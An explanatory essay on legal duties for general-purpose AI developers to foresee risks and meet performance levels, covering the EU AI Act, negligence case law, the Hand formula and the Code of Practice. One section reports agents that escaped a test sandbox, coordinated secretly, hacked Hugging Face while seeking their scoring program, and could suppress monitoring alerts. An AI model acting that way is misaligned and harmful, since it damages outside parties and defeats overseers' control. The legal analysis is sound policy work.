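# Duties to foresee risks and meet performance thresholds in the regulation of general-purpose AI

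## The two duties and the kinds of rule they belong to

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products, so it has no single intended use. For example, the large language model behind a chatbot can draft a contract, write software, tutor a child and answer questions about viruses. Lawmakers have proposed two duties for the developers of such models: to identify the risks they could reasonably foresee, and to ensure that the model reaches a set level of performance or safety. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether either duty would reduce harm and whether it would help or hinder safety research.

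Both duties appeared in a single article of a draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators later dropped the article, but it is a convenient place to start because its drafters had to word both duties at once and fit them to a kind of product that European law had not been written for.

### Products without a purpose

Under European product-safety law, a product's safety is judged against its intended use, and the EU's AI Act kept this starting point. Article 3 of the Act defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, software that sorts job applications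 has a clear purpose, and its developer can guess that some employer will also use it to choose which existing staff to dismiss. The developer can test for both uses.

These definitions are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argued that product-safety law cannot work without an intended purpose, and that a foundation model has countless possible purposes, many of which nobody foresaw during development. (Foundation model was the usual term in 2023 for what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model.) The essay also objected to the European Commission's original plan, which sorted AI by use and put the strictest rules on the riskiest uses, because a model that can pick up new tasks does not stay in one class. Misuse is hard to define too, since it means a departure from some proper use. A developer could write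 "general assistance" in its documents as the intended purpose, but that would exclude almost nothing.

Lawmakers could have regulated only the companies that build products on the model, each of which has a purpose in mind. The Future of Life Institute's campaign document *Protect the EU AI Act* objected that some properties, including cybersecurity and predictability, cannot be dealt with in the finished product alone, and that a flaw in one model spreads to everything built on it. Teichmann (2026) reaches a similar view of the final Act from general principles, arguing that those who design and train a model should have duties of transparency and safety because duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

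### Article 28b

The European Parliament took this route in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a set of amendments to the Commission's proposal. They passed on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's own summary of the vote. The new Article 28b dealt with foundation models. Inside Privacy reported in *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* that the Parliament defined these as models trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, in order to put it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider had to comply before the model reached the market. The duties applied even if the model was free or released under an open-source licence, as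 the law firm Sidley noted in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

The duty to identify risks came first in the list. In the committee wording that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted, a provider had to show, "through appropriate design, testing and analysis", that it had identified, reduced and mitigated "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This work had to start before development and continue through it. An annex required the provider's entry in an EU database to list the foreseeable risks, the measures taken against each, and the risks that remained, with an explanation of why the provider could not remove them.

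A reasonably foreseeable risk is one that a careful developer in the same position would have anticipated, whether or not this developer did. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the economic think tank Bruegel, gives a clear example. Over 60 per cent of websites are in English, so OpenAI knew that the training data for its GPT-4 model had a language bias, and it could foresee inaccuracy and discrimination as a result. Bruegel conceded that no provider can list every use of a foundation model in advance, but argued that providers usually know some of the places where problems will start. This argument is persuasive for a bias visible in the training data, but less clearly so for a harm that depends on what someone else later does with the model.

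The duty to reach a level appeared two points later. A provider had to design and develop the model so that, throughout its life, it achieved "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity. The article defined none of these terms, which have different origins.

Performance is how well the model does the tasks that people give it. Predictability is how far the developer can tell in advance what the model will do, including how it will answer inputs nobody has tried and what abilities it will have after training. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that such abilities can emerge without anyone intending or predicting them, but adds that some researchers doubt this. Interpretability is how far people can work out why a model gave a particular answer. Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research,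 means that people can correct a system, change it or switch it off without the system working against them. For safety, the nearest thing to a definition was a general principle elsewhere in the Parliament's text, which called for systems that minimise unintended and unexpected harm and that withstand attempts to turn them to unlawful use. Cybersecurity overlaps with the requirement to withstand such attempts, and in ordinary use means protecting the model and the computers it runs on against intrusion, theft and tampering.

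Improving one of these six can worsen another. For example, a model that becomes better at virology has improved in performance, but may have become less safe for the same reason.

The article set no numerical value for any of the six levels. Providers were to assess them by "appropriate methods", such as evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing. The word "appropriate" therefore applied to both the levels and the methods of measuring them. Industry did not necessarily object to such wording. In its recommendations for the final negotiations, Microsoft (2023) asked lawmakers to require "appropriate" technical documentation from foundation-model providers instead of the draft's "extensive" documentation. Vague wording lets the parties argue later about what is required, and the party with the most technical knowledge may expect to do well in that argument.

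### What became of the article

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Parliament and of the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. The Council had written its own provision on general-purpose AI, Article 4b, and the two sides reached a political deal on 8 December 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of that deal, describes the change in its subtitle as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk, and lists uncertainty over benchmarking methods among the remaining problems. The final Act, passed in 2024, replaced Article 28b with other duties, the heaviest of which fall only on providers of models with systemic risk. It dropped the list of six appropriate levels but kept a duty of adequate cybersecurity for those models.

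The EU's AI Act retains foreseeability in its definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of the harm they do, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", to fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health or society in general. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, uses the same wording in its examples, which include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

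In Article 28b, "reasonably foreseeable" limited the duty, so a provider had no duty to address a risk that no careful developer would have foreseen. In Article 3(65), the phrase widens the category to include effects that have not yet happened if someone could reasonably foresee them. Effects that have already happened count whether or not anyone foresaw them.

### One requirement written four ways

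Whether either duty is a good idea depends partly on what kind of rule it is. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or at the outputs of its actions, which include harm to other people. A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage. It requires the firm to assess its own risks and plan for them, and usually to follow the plan. A prescriptive rule (they call it technology-based) intervenes when the firm acts, and requires a particular technique or step. A performance-based rule intervenes at the output stage, setting the result the firm must achieve and leaving the method to the firm.

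A principle is a broadly worded requirement, and people work out exactly what it requires when they apply it. It can aim at any stage, but it is less specific than the other three kinds of rule. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a requirement that developers fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of the model's answers. Specific rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

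The table below shows how one requirement, that a model should not help anyone make a biological weapon, could be written in each form. The wordings are illustrative, and the 1 per cent figure is arbitrary.

| Kind of rule | What it fixes | The requirement in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The technique | Before training, the developer must remove from the training data every paper on the regulator's list of research on making pathogens more dangerous. |
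| Performance-based | The result | On the regulator's set of test requests, the released model may give usable help towards a biological weapon in no more than 1 per cent of cases. |
| Management-based | The firm's own planning | The developer must work out how its model could help someone make a biological weapon, write down its measures against this, carry them out, check that they work and keep records. |
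| Principle | The aim | Models must not give meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. |

A duty to identify risks belongs in the third row. Coglianese and Lazer include hazard identification among the usual elements of a management plan, and two of their cases show the duty in older industries. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they can control each one, and set their own limits at those points. The department does not approve the plans in advance, but it can find a plant in violation if its plan is inadequate or if contaminated food leaves the plant. After the Bhopal accident of 1984, which killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators also wrote a rule on hazardous chemicals that centers on each firm's analysis of what could go wrong in each of its processes.

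The comparison is limited because a chemical plant's operator can list its processes, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the ways people will use it. Requiring firms only to identify risks may also achieve little. A Massachusetts law requires firms to draw up plans to use less of certain toxic chemicals, but does not require them to follow those plans. Article 28b went further by requiring providers to reduce risks as well as identify them.

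A threshold belongs in the second row. It resembles a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, which lets the employer choose between better ventilation, masks and a different chemical. The "appropriate levels" of Article 28b had the form of a performance-based duty, but they worked as a principle as long as no one had set a number.

Both duties are prescriptive in the everyday sense, in which every binding rule prescribes something. Neither has to be prescriptive in the narrower sense, but either can become so depending on how it is drafted. A regulator could dictate how developers look for risks, as in another of Schuett and colleagues' sample rules, which requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. A regulator could also set a performance threshold so strict that only one known technique meets it.

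The label matters because each kind of rule fails differently. Coglianese and Lazer's main objection to prescriptive rules is that a firm required to use a given technology has no reason to look for a better one. This objection is serious in a field where safety techniques are still immature, but applying it to the other two kinds of rule would require further argument. Performance-based rules fail when the government cannot measure the result, or a proxy that tracks it closely, at a reasonable cost. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns regulators against treating these rules as a cure-all. Management-based rules fail when firms plan for show. If the regulator cannot make firms include the public's interest in their planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect costly plans to go largely unexecuted.

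Their framework also gives a rough test for choosing among the kinds of rule. Prescriptive rules suit an industry whose firms work alike and whose technology is stable. Performance-based rules suit harms that are easy to measure. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. The companies that train the most capable models resemble one another at any given moment, but their technology changes quickly, which counts against prescriptive rules. It is harder to judge whether the harms can be measured easily. A regulator cannot wait to count biological attacks, so it would have to rely on test scores, which are useful only if they reflect the actual danger.

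The case for a threshold depends on whether any current test is good enough for a regulator to block a model because of its score, and on who would choose the pass mark. For the duty to identify risks, it is hard to say what a careful developer would have foreseen in a model whose uses nobody can list. The effects of both duties also depend on how developers would respond. A company held responsible for every risk it should have foreseen might look harder for risks, or it might mostly get better at documenting them. A fixed threshold might lead safety researchers to study the danger itself, or only to work on passing the test.

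## When a risk counts as reasonably foreseeable

Reasonable foreseeability has its longest history in negligence law, under which people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. British and American judges have worked out its meaning case by case since the nineteenth century. An EU court applying the AI Act would not have to follow their decisions, but it would face the same problems.

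A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming them), that the defendant fell short of the care required, that this caused the claimant's loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. Judges also consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty existed and how much care it required, so it matters at nearly every stage of a case.

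### The careful person in the same position

Judges compare the defendant with a careful person in the same position, whatever the defendant expected. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), a plug in a water main failed during an exceptionally hard frost and flooded a house. The company had built the main to cope with ordinary winters, and the judges thought a reasonable person would have done the same. The standard rises with expertise, so a surgeon has to match a competent surgeon, and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) would presumably have to match a careful frontier developer.

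Judges treat people as knowing whatever reasonable inquiry would have revealed, even if they never inquired. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held the makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so they had to follow the research and test their own products. But people are held only to what someone could have found out at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The injections paralysed two patients in 1947. Lord Justice Denning refused to look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", because a textbook first drew attention to the danger in 1951.

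The defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but need not have been able to foresee exactly how it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the explosion that followed burned one of them badly. The House of Lords found for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

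Whether a risk counts as reasonably foreseeable depends heavily on the evidence, as two cases about the same fire show. In 1951 the crew of a ship, the *Wagon Mound*, spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding at a nearby wharf set it alight. The wharf's owner sued the ship's operator and lost in 1961. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided that the operator was liable only for harm of a foreseeable kind, and that on the evidence in that case nobody could reasonably have expected oil on water to burn. The owners of two damaged ships also sued, and won in 1966 with different evidence, which suggested that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire.

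A foreseeable risk need not be known or probable. Consider a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine. If the developer's testers have seen this happen, the risk is known. If nobody tested for it, the risk is still foreseeable, because a careful developer would expect people to ask about medicines. If the chatbot gets one dose in 500 wrong, an error in any given answer is improbable but still foreseeable. However, the risk that a wrong dose kills a head of state and starts a war is merely conceivable, not reasonably foreseeable. In *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), the High Court of Australia held that a risk is foreseeable unless it is "far-fetched or fanciful", and so accepted that a quite unlikely event can be foreseeable.

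A foreseeable risk does not always call for a precaution. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Batsmen had hit balls into that road about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee another one. The House of Lords nonetheless thought the chance of injury so small that a reasonable club could ignore it. Some further test has to separate the risks people may ignore from the rest.

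### The Hand formula

The best-known version of that test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, and the question was whether its owner shared the blame for having nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote the answer as an inequality. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Hand thought the owner should have kept an attendant on board during working hours. American judges rarely calculate anything in this way, but the three quantities are the ones they weigh.

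Suppose a developer is about to test a model with strong hacking skills. To use invented numbers, disconnecting the test computers completely from the internet would cost $5 million in equipment and delay, and if the model escaped and damaged hospitals or power companies, the loss would be $10 billion. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of such an escape is above 1 in 2,000 ($5 million divided by $10 billion).

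| Probability of escape in the test | Expected loss (P × L) | Is the $5 million precaution due? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | $5 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | No |

This assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of disaster. If cutting the connection only halved that probability, the break-even point would move to 1 in 1,000.

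Nobody can say which row of the table is right. The owner of a fleet of barges can count how many break loose in a year. But a developer that wanted 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of escape was below 1 in 2,000 would need about 6,000 comparable tests without an escape, and the models and the computers around them would change too much during that time for the tests to be comparable. The developer therefore has to rely on expert judgement. If one competent expert estimated 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10,000, neither could refute the other, yet the developer would be careless only on the first estimate.

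The size of the loss is also uncertain. If it were $100 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 20,000. With losses that large, an expensive precaution can look necessary at probabilities too small for anyone to rule out, so the result depends mostly on how the person doing the calculation treats numbers they cannot check.

The formula still gives clear answers about cheap precautions. With the same $10 billion loss, it requires a $50,000 step that removes the risk at any probability above 1 in 200,000, and few people would insist that the real probability was lower. This was roughly the reasoning in the second *Wagon Mound* case. The risk of fire was small, but the crew had no good reason to let the oil escape, so a careful engineer would have stopped it. In AI development, keeping records of what a model does under test is much cheaper than delaying a release by six months.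 Foreseeability can therefore support a duty to keep those records with far less argument about probabilities than a duty to delay.

### Jailbreaks and surprises in training

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and users look for wording that gets round the refusal, a practice known as jailbreaking. A developer can predict that people will try this and that some will succeed, since it has happened to one model after another, but it cannot predict the wording they will use. By the reasoning in *Hughes*, the risk is still foreseeable, because the wording only affects how the harm comes about, and the kind of harm, such as help with writing malicious software, is easy to foresee.

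It is harder to decide whether a developer should be liable for what a stranger does on purpose. English judges are reluctant to impose liability in such cases. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema that spread to neighbouring buildings, and the House of Lords refused to hold the cinema's owner responsible. An exception applies to someone who creates a "source of danger" that others then misuse. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, considered this exception in a legal statement on how English law treats unintended harm caused by AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for building a model without suitable safeguards when it knew what harm misuse could cause. The taskforce expected such cases to be rare, and thought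 that the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be.

The taskforce took a similar view of unintended harm. The maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses", partly because it is hard to show that the developer could have foreseen one particular use among so many. The words "insufficiently tested" are hard to reconcile with constructive knowledge. If a developer owed nothing for uses it should have tested but did not, ignorance would be a defence, and the asbestos makers in *Borel* could have used it. The statement is also only an opinion about what courts would do, although the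 taskforce expects them to adapt existing negligence law to AI without much difficulty.

When an ability appears unexpectedly in training, whether its risks are foreseeable depends on when foreseeability is judged. Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and it turns out to be good at planning the synthesis of toxic chemicals. Before training, a careful developer might have had no reason to expect this, especially if earlier models had shown no sign of it. Once the model exists, constructive knowledge covers whatever reasonable tests would have found, so a developer that released it without those tests could not claim the risk was unforeseeable. Once an outside researcher has published an example, the developer ought to know about it.

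This argument is circular, because developers mostly test for dangers they have already thought of. Evidence from earlier models partly solves this problem. If a model's predecessors could already break into computers, only the extent of its improvement would be a surprise, and a careful developer would have tested for it. But the reasoning in *Roe* would probably excuse a developer that missed an ability with no precedent.

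### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. They ran as agents, systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have had no internet access.

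According to OpenAI's account, summarised in MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*, the agents exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability to get onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other software flaws to reach the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said they were looking for the answers to the benchmark problems on which it was scoring them, but an investigation published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring program worked. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

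The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had got into a small number of its internal datasets and some service credentials, but it saw no sign that they had altered the models, datasets or software it offers to the public. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and has said it learned of it only after Hugging Face told it. It later called the episode a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

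### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state has yet to prove any of the complaint's allegations.

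Several of the allegations concern what OpenAI knew, or could have known, before the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task, yet removed or left out the safeguards it builds into its public products when it ran experiments. In the weeks before the attack, the state claims, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. One incident the state cites, in which OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, dates from June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

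The missed signs are the state's best evidence, if it can prove them. They would show that ordinary monitoring would have revealed the problem, which is what constructive knowledge means, and make it much harder to argue that an escape was very unlikely.

Other allegations are weaker evidence of foreseeability than they seem. The state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They are relevant to what OpenAI should have foreseen in July only if some of them happened earlier and a careful developer would have noticed. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress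 monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That disclosure is a good reason to expect trouble in future, but it came three months after the attack.

The state makes two claims, neither of them for negligence. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, alleges among other things that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The second is for public nuisance, an interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court could therefore decide the case without saying what a careful developer would have foreseen. The nuisance claim does involve a comparison much like Hand's, since the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state is seeking repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, a penalty of $2,500 from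 each defendant for each violation, and orders requiring OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its test environments.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and open effort to understand the problem since July and would keep working with the attorney general's office. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. At that time, no court was known to have ruled on any of them.

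Pusateri's reply could help either side. If every major developer has the same problem, OpenAI may have been no less careful than its competitors. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to hear the forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand, who also decided that case, held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. And if the other developers had identified the problem before July, that would be evidence that a careful developer would have foreseen it. Four non-profit organisations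 have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI over the July attack and later incidents, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before California's complaint.

Under *Hughes*, negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the details of how it happened. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", and it is hard to believe that anyone predicted that hundreds of agents would coordinate on an unauthorised message board and break into that particular company to learn about their own test. Nobody knew of the vulnerability through which they got out. But the kind of harm was a break-in at someone else's computers by a model being tested for its ability to break into computers. Such a model might well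 find a flaw in its sandbox that people had missed, since finding flaws is the skill being tested. The state therefore has the stronger argument on the kind of harm. Whether it is fair to call the attack "entirely" foreseeable depends on evidence about the weeks before it that no court has yet examined.

Hindsight bias is also a reason to distrust anyone's confidence, including the state's, about whether a risk was foreseeable. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those told that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

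### Everything or nothing

How foreseeable an event is depends on how broadly one describes it. Any developer can foresee that someone will use a general-purpose model to hurt somebody, but nobody can foresee that a particular person will use a particular sentence to obtain a particular piece of code. Critics of a foreseeability duty can therefore say that for a model with countless uses it covers either everything or nothing, depending on how broadly the event is described, which the law leaves open. The UK taskforce came close to the view that the duty covers nothing when it doubted that a developer could foresee a particular use. California's argument relies on a much broader description.

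Negligence law can handle this problem because a court always has an accident to consider. The judge in *Hughes* only had to decide whether burns were the kind of harm that could happen around an open manhole, not list everything that could go wrong there. A developer who must identify risks before release has no accident to start from. It has to write the list without knowing how finely to divide the risks, and a regulator can always think of one that is missing. The objection is therefore stronger against a regulatory duty than against the court-made rule that the idea of foreseeability comes from.

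One reply is to limit the kinds of harm the duty covers, as some statutes do. If a law names, for example, weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks on outside computers, and models that escape their developers' control, it fixes the level of description in advance, and people can answer whether a careful developer would have foreseen a cyberattack. The attack on Hugging Face would fall within that list. The drawback is that lawmakers must foresee the harms themselves, and the duty does not cover a harm they missed, even if it later becomes obvious to developers.

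Lawmakers could also tie the test to the state of the art, so that a developer must foresee what the best available knowledge and methods would reveal at the time. This is close to what courts already do with professionals. The UK taskforce expects judges to look at industry guidance, expert evidence and testing, and expects the standard to change as practice changes. Judging developers by what could be known at the time also keeps hindsight out, as Denning wanted in *Roe*. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and they know far more about them than anyone else. They would set their own standard if the state of the art meant what they usually do. Defining it as what they could do, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, avoids this problem but requires someone outside those companies to know enough to say what they could do.

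A third approach is to treat published research as notice, so that a developer counts as knowing about a danger once credible work on it is in print. *Borel* already points this way. Publications are dated, which makes it much easier to settle what a developer should have known and when. However, researchers and commentators have published speculation about nearly every disaster that AI might cause, and if all of it counted, the duty would cover everything again. A lawmaker could count only dangers that someone has demonstrated and someone else has reproduced. Developers could then work from a list, but the first harm of each new kind would tend to fall outside it. If Delangue was right that nothing like the July attack had happened before, this rule might have excused OpenAI for it, while binding every developer that ran a similar test afterwards.

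## How laws write the duty to identify risks

Most recent laws and bills on frontier AI limit the duty to foresee risks by naming the harms it covers. They differ on which harms count, whether the duty applies before harm occurs or only afterwards, who decides whether a developer has met it, and what the penalties are for a breach. These differences matter more than whether a law says "foreseeable" or "reasonably foreseeable", because the same word can determine what a company has to write down under one law and whether the government can stop a model under another.

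### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one duty for finished products and another for the most capable models. Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, which are mostly products with a set purpose in a sensitive area, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans. Their providers must run a risk management process throughout the product's life. They must first identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must then estimate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them.

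The words "reasonably foreseeable" set a standard close to constructive knowledge, meaning what a provider should have known. Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act applies the same test to misuse. For example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants may tell recruiters to read every application, but it can still foresee that a busy recruiter will read only the top ten. It therefore has to consider which applicants this would disadvantage.

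Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. The maker of hiring software, for example, has no duty under this article to deal with an employer who discriminates at the interview.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training exceeded a compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The article mentions neither an intended purpose nor reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse comes up only in Recital 110, as one of the conditions that influence systemic risk.

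"Possible" is much broader than "reasonably foreseeable". Read alone, it would cover any risk that anyone could imagine. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) narrows it by referring to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a provider could argue that Article 55 does not cover a risk nobody could have foreseen. But under the definition, a model's reach is an alternative to such effects, so an unforeseeable risk from a model with hundreds of millions of users might still count.

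Both duties apply before release and continue afterwards. National authorities enforce Article 9 in most cases, while the European Commission enforces Article 55 through its AI Office. The Commission's powers to request information, examine models and have them recalled began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine for a breach of either article is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

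However, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that searched carefully but missed a risk would have a defence against the fine, but the Commission could still ask it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

### Risk identification in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a provider should search for systemic risks, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission approved it in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with Article 55 in some other adequate way. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Code binds neither companies nor courts. But the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement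 on whether signatories keep to the Code, so in practice they have good reason to treat it as binding.

A signatory first lists candidate risks, working from five types in the Code: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses, along with information from the AI Office and the Act's panel of scientific advisers. It must also use information that does not depend on the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes literature reviews, studies of past incidents, forecasts of trends and consultation with experts. A signatory could hardly plead ignorance of a well-known published danger, because reading the literature is part of the task.

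Next the provider analyses the nature and source of each candidate risk. Under the Code, it considers whether the risk is specific to the most capable models, whether its impact would be significant and whether it could spread through products that other companies build. The Code also lists features that make a risk worse, such as speed and irreversibility. The source might be an ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, or a tendency, such as deceiving users. It might also be how people deploy the model, such as giving it access to a bank account.

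The signatory itself then decides which candidate risks are systemic, though it must report its reasoning to the AI Office. Suppose its list includes invented legal citations and users' emotional dependence on the model. It would probably exclude invented citations, since much weaker models produce them too. Emotional dependence is harder to exclude, because public mental health is among the Code's own examples of what a signatory should consider, and a more capable model might well be better at keeping people talking.

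Four risks do not depend on that decision, because every signatory must treat them as systemic:

- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause such an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible.
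- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The signatory may conclude that its model adds little to one of these risks, but it has to do the assessment first.

The last step is to write scenarios that describe how each systemic risk could turn into harm. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a small criminal group that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software and then locks the patient records. A useful version would also specify what the group could do without the model, what the model adds and how many hospitals run the same software. The signatory uses its scenarios when it models each risk and estimates the probability and severity of harm, so a danger that appears in no scenario may never be tested separately.

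The Code requires an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail, and lets the signatory decide what is appropriate. Negligence law has the same problem with how broadly to describe an event, but here the signatory chooses the description. A signatory could write one vague scenario about hacking and run one general test. The AI Office can object, but only if it notices what is missing.

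The Code requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for abilities not covered by any scenario. This is a sensible way to partly address the worry that developers test only for dangers they have already imagined, although its value depends on how much of it a company does.

The signatory must finish the whole process before releasing the model, and may release it only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. It must repeat the process if the assumptions behind that judgement no longer hold or if use of the model changes substantially.

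### California's first attempt

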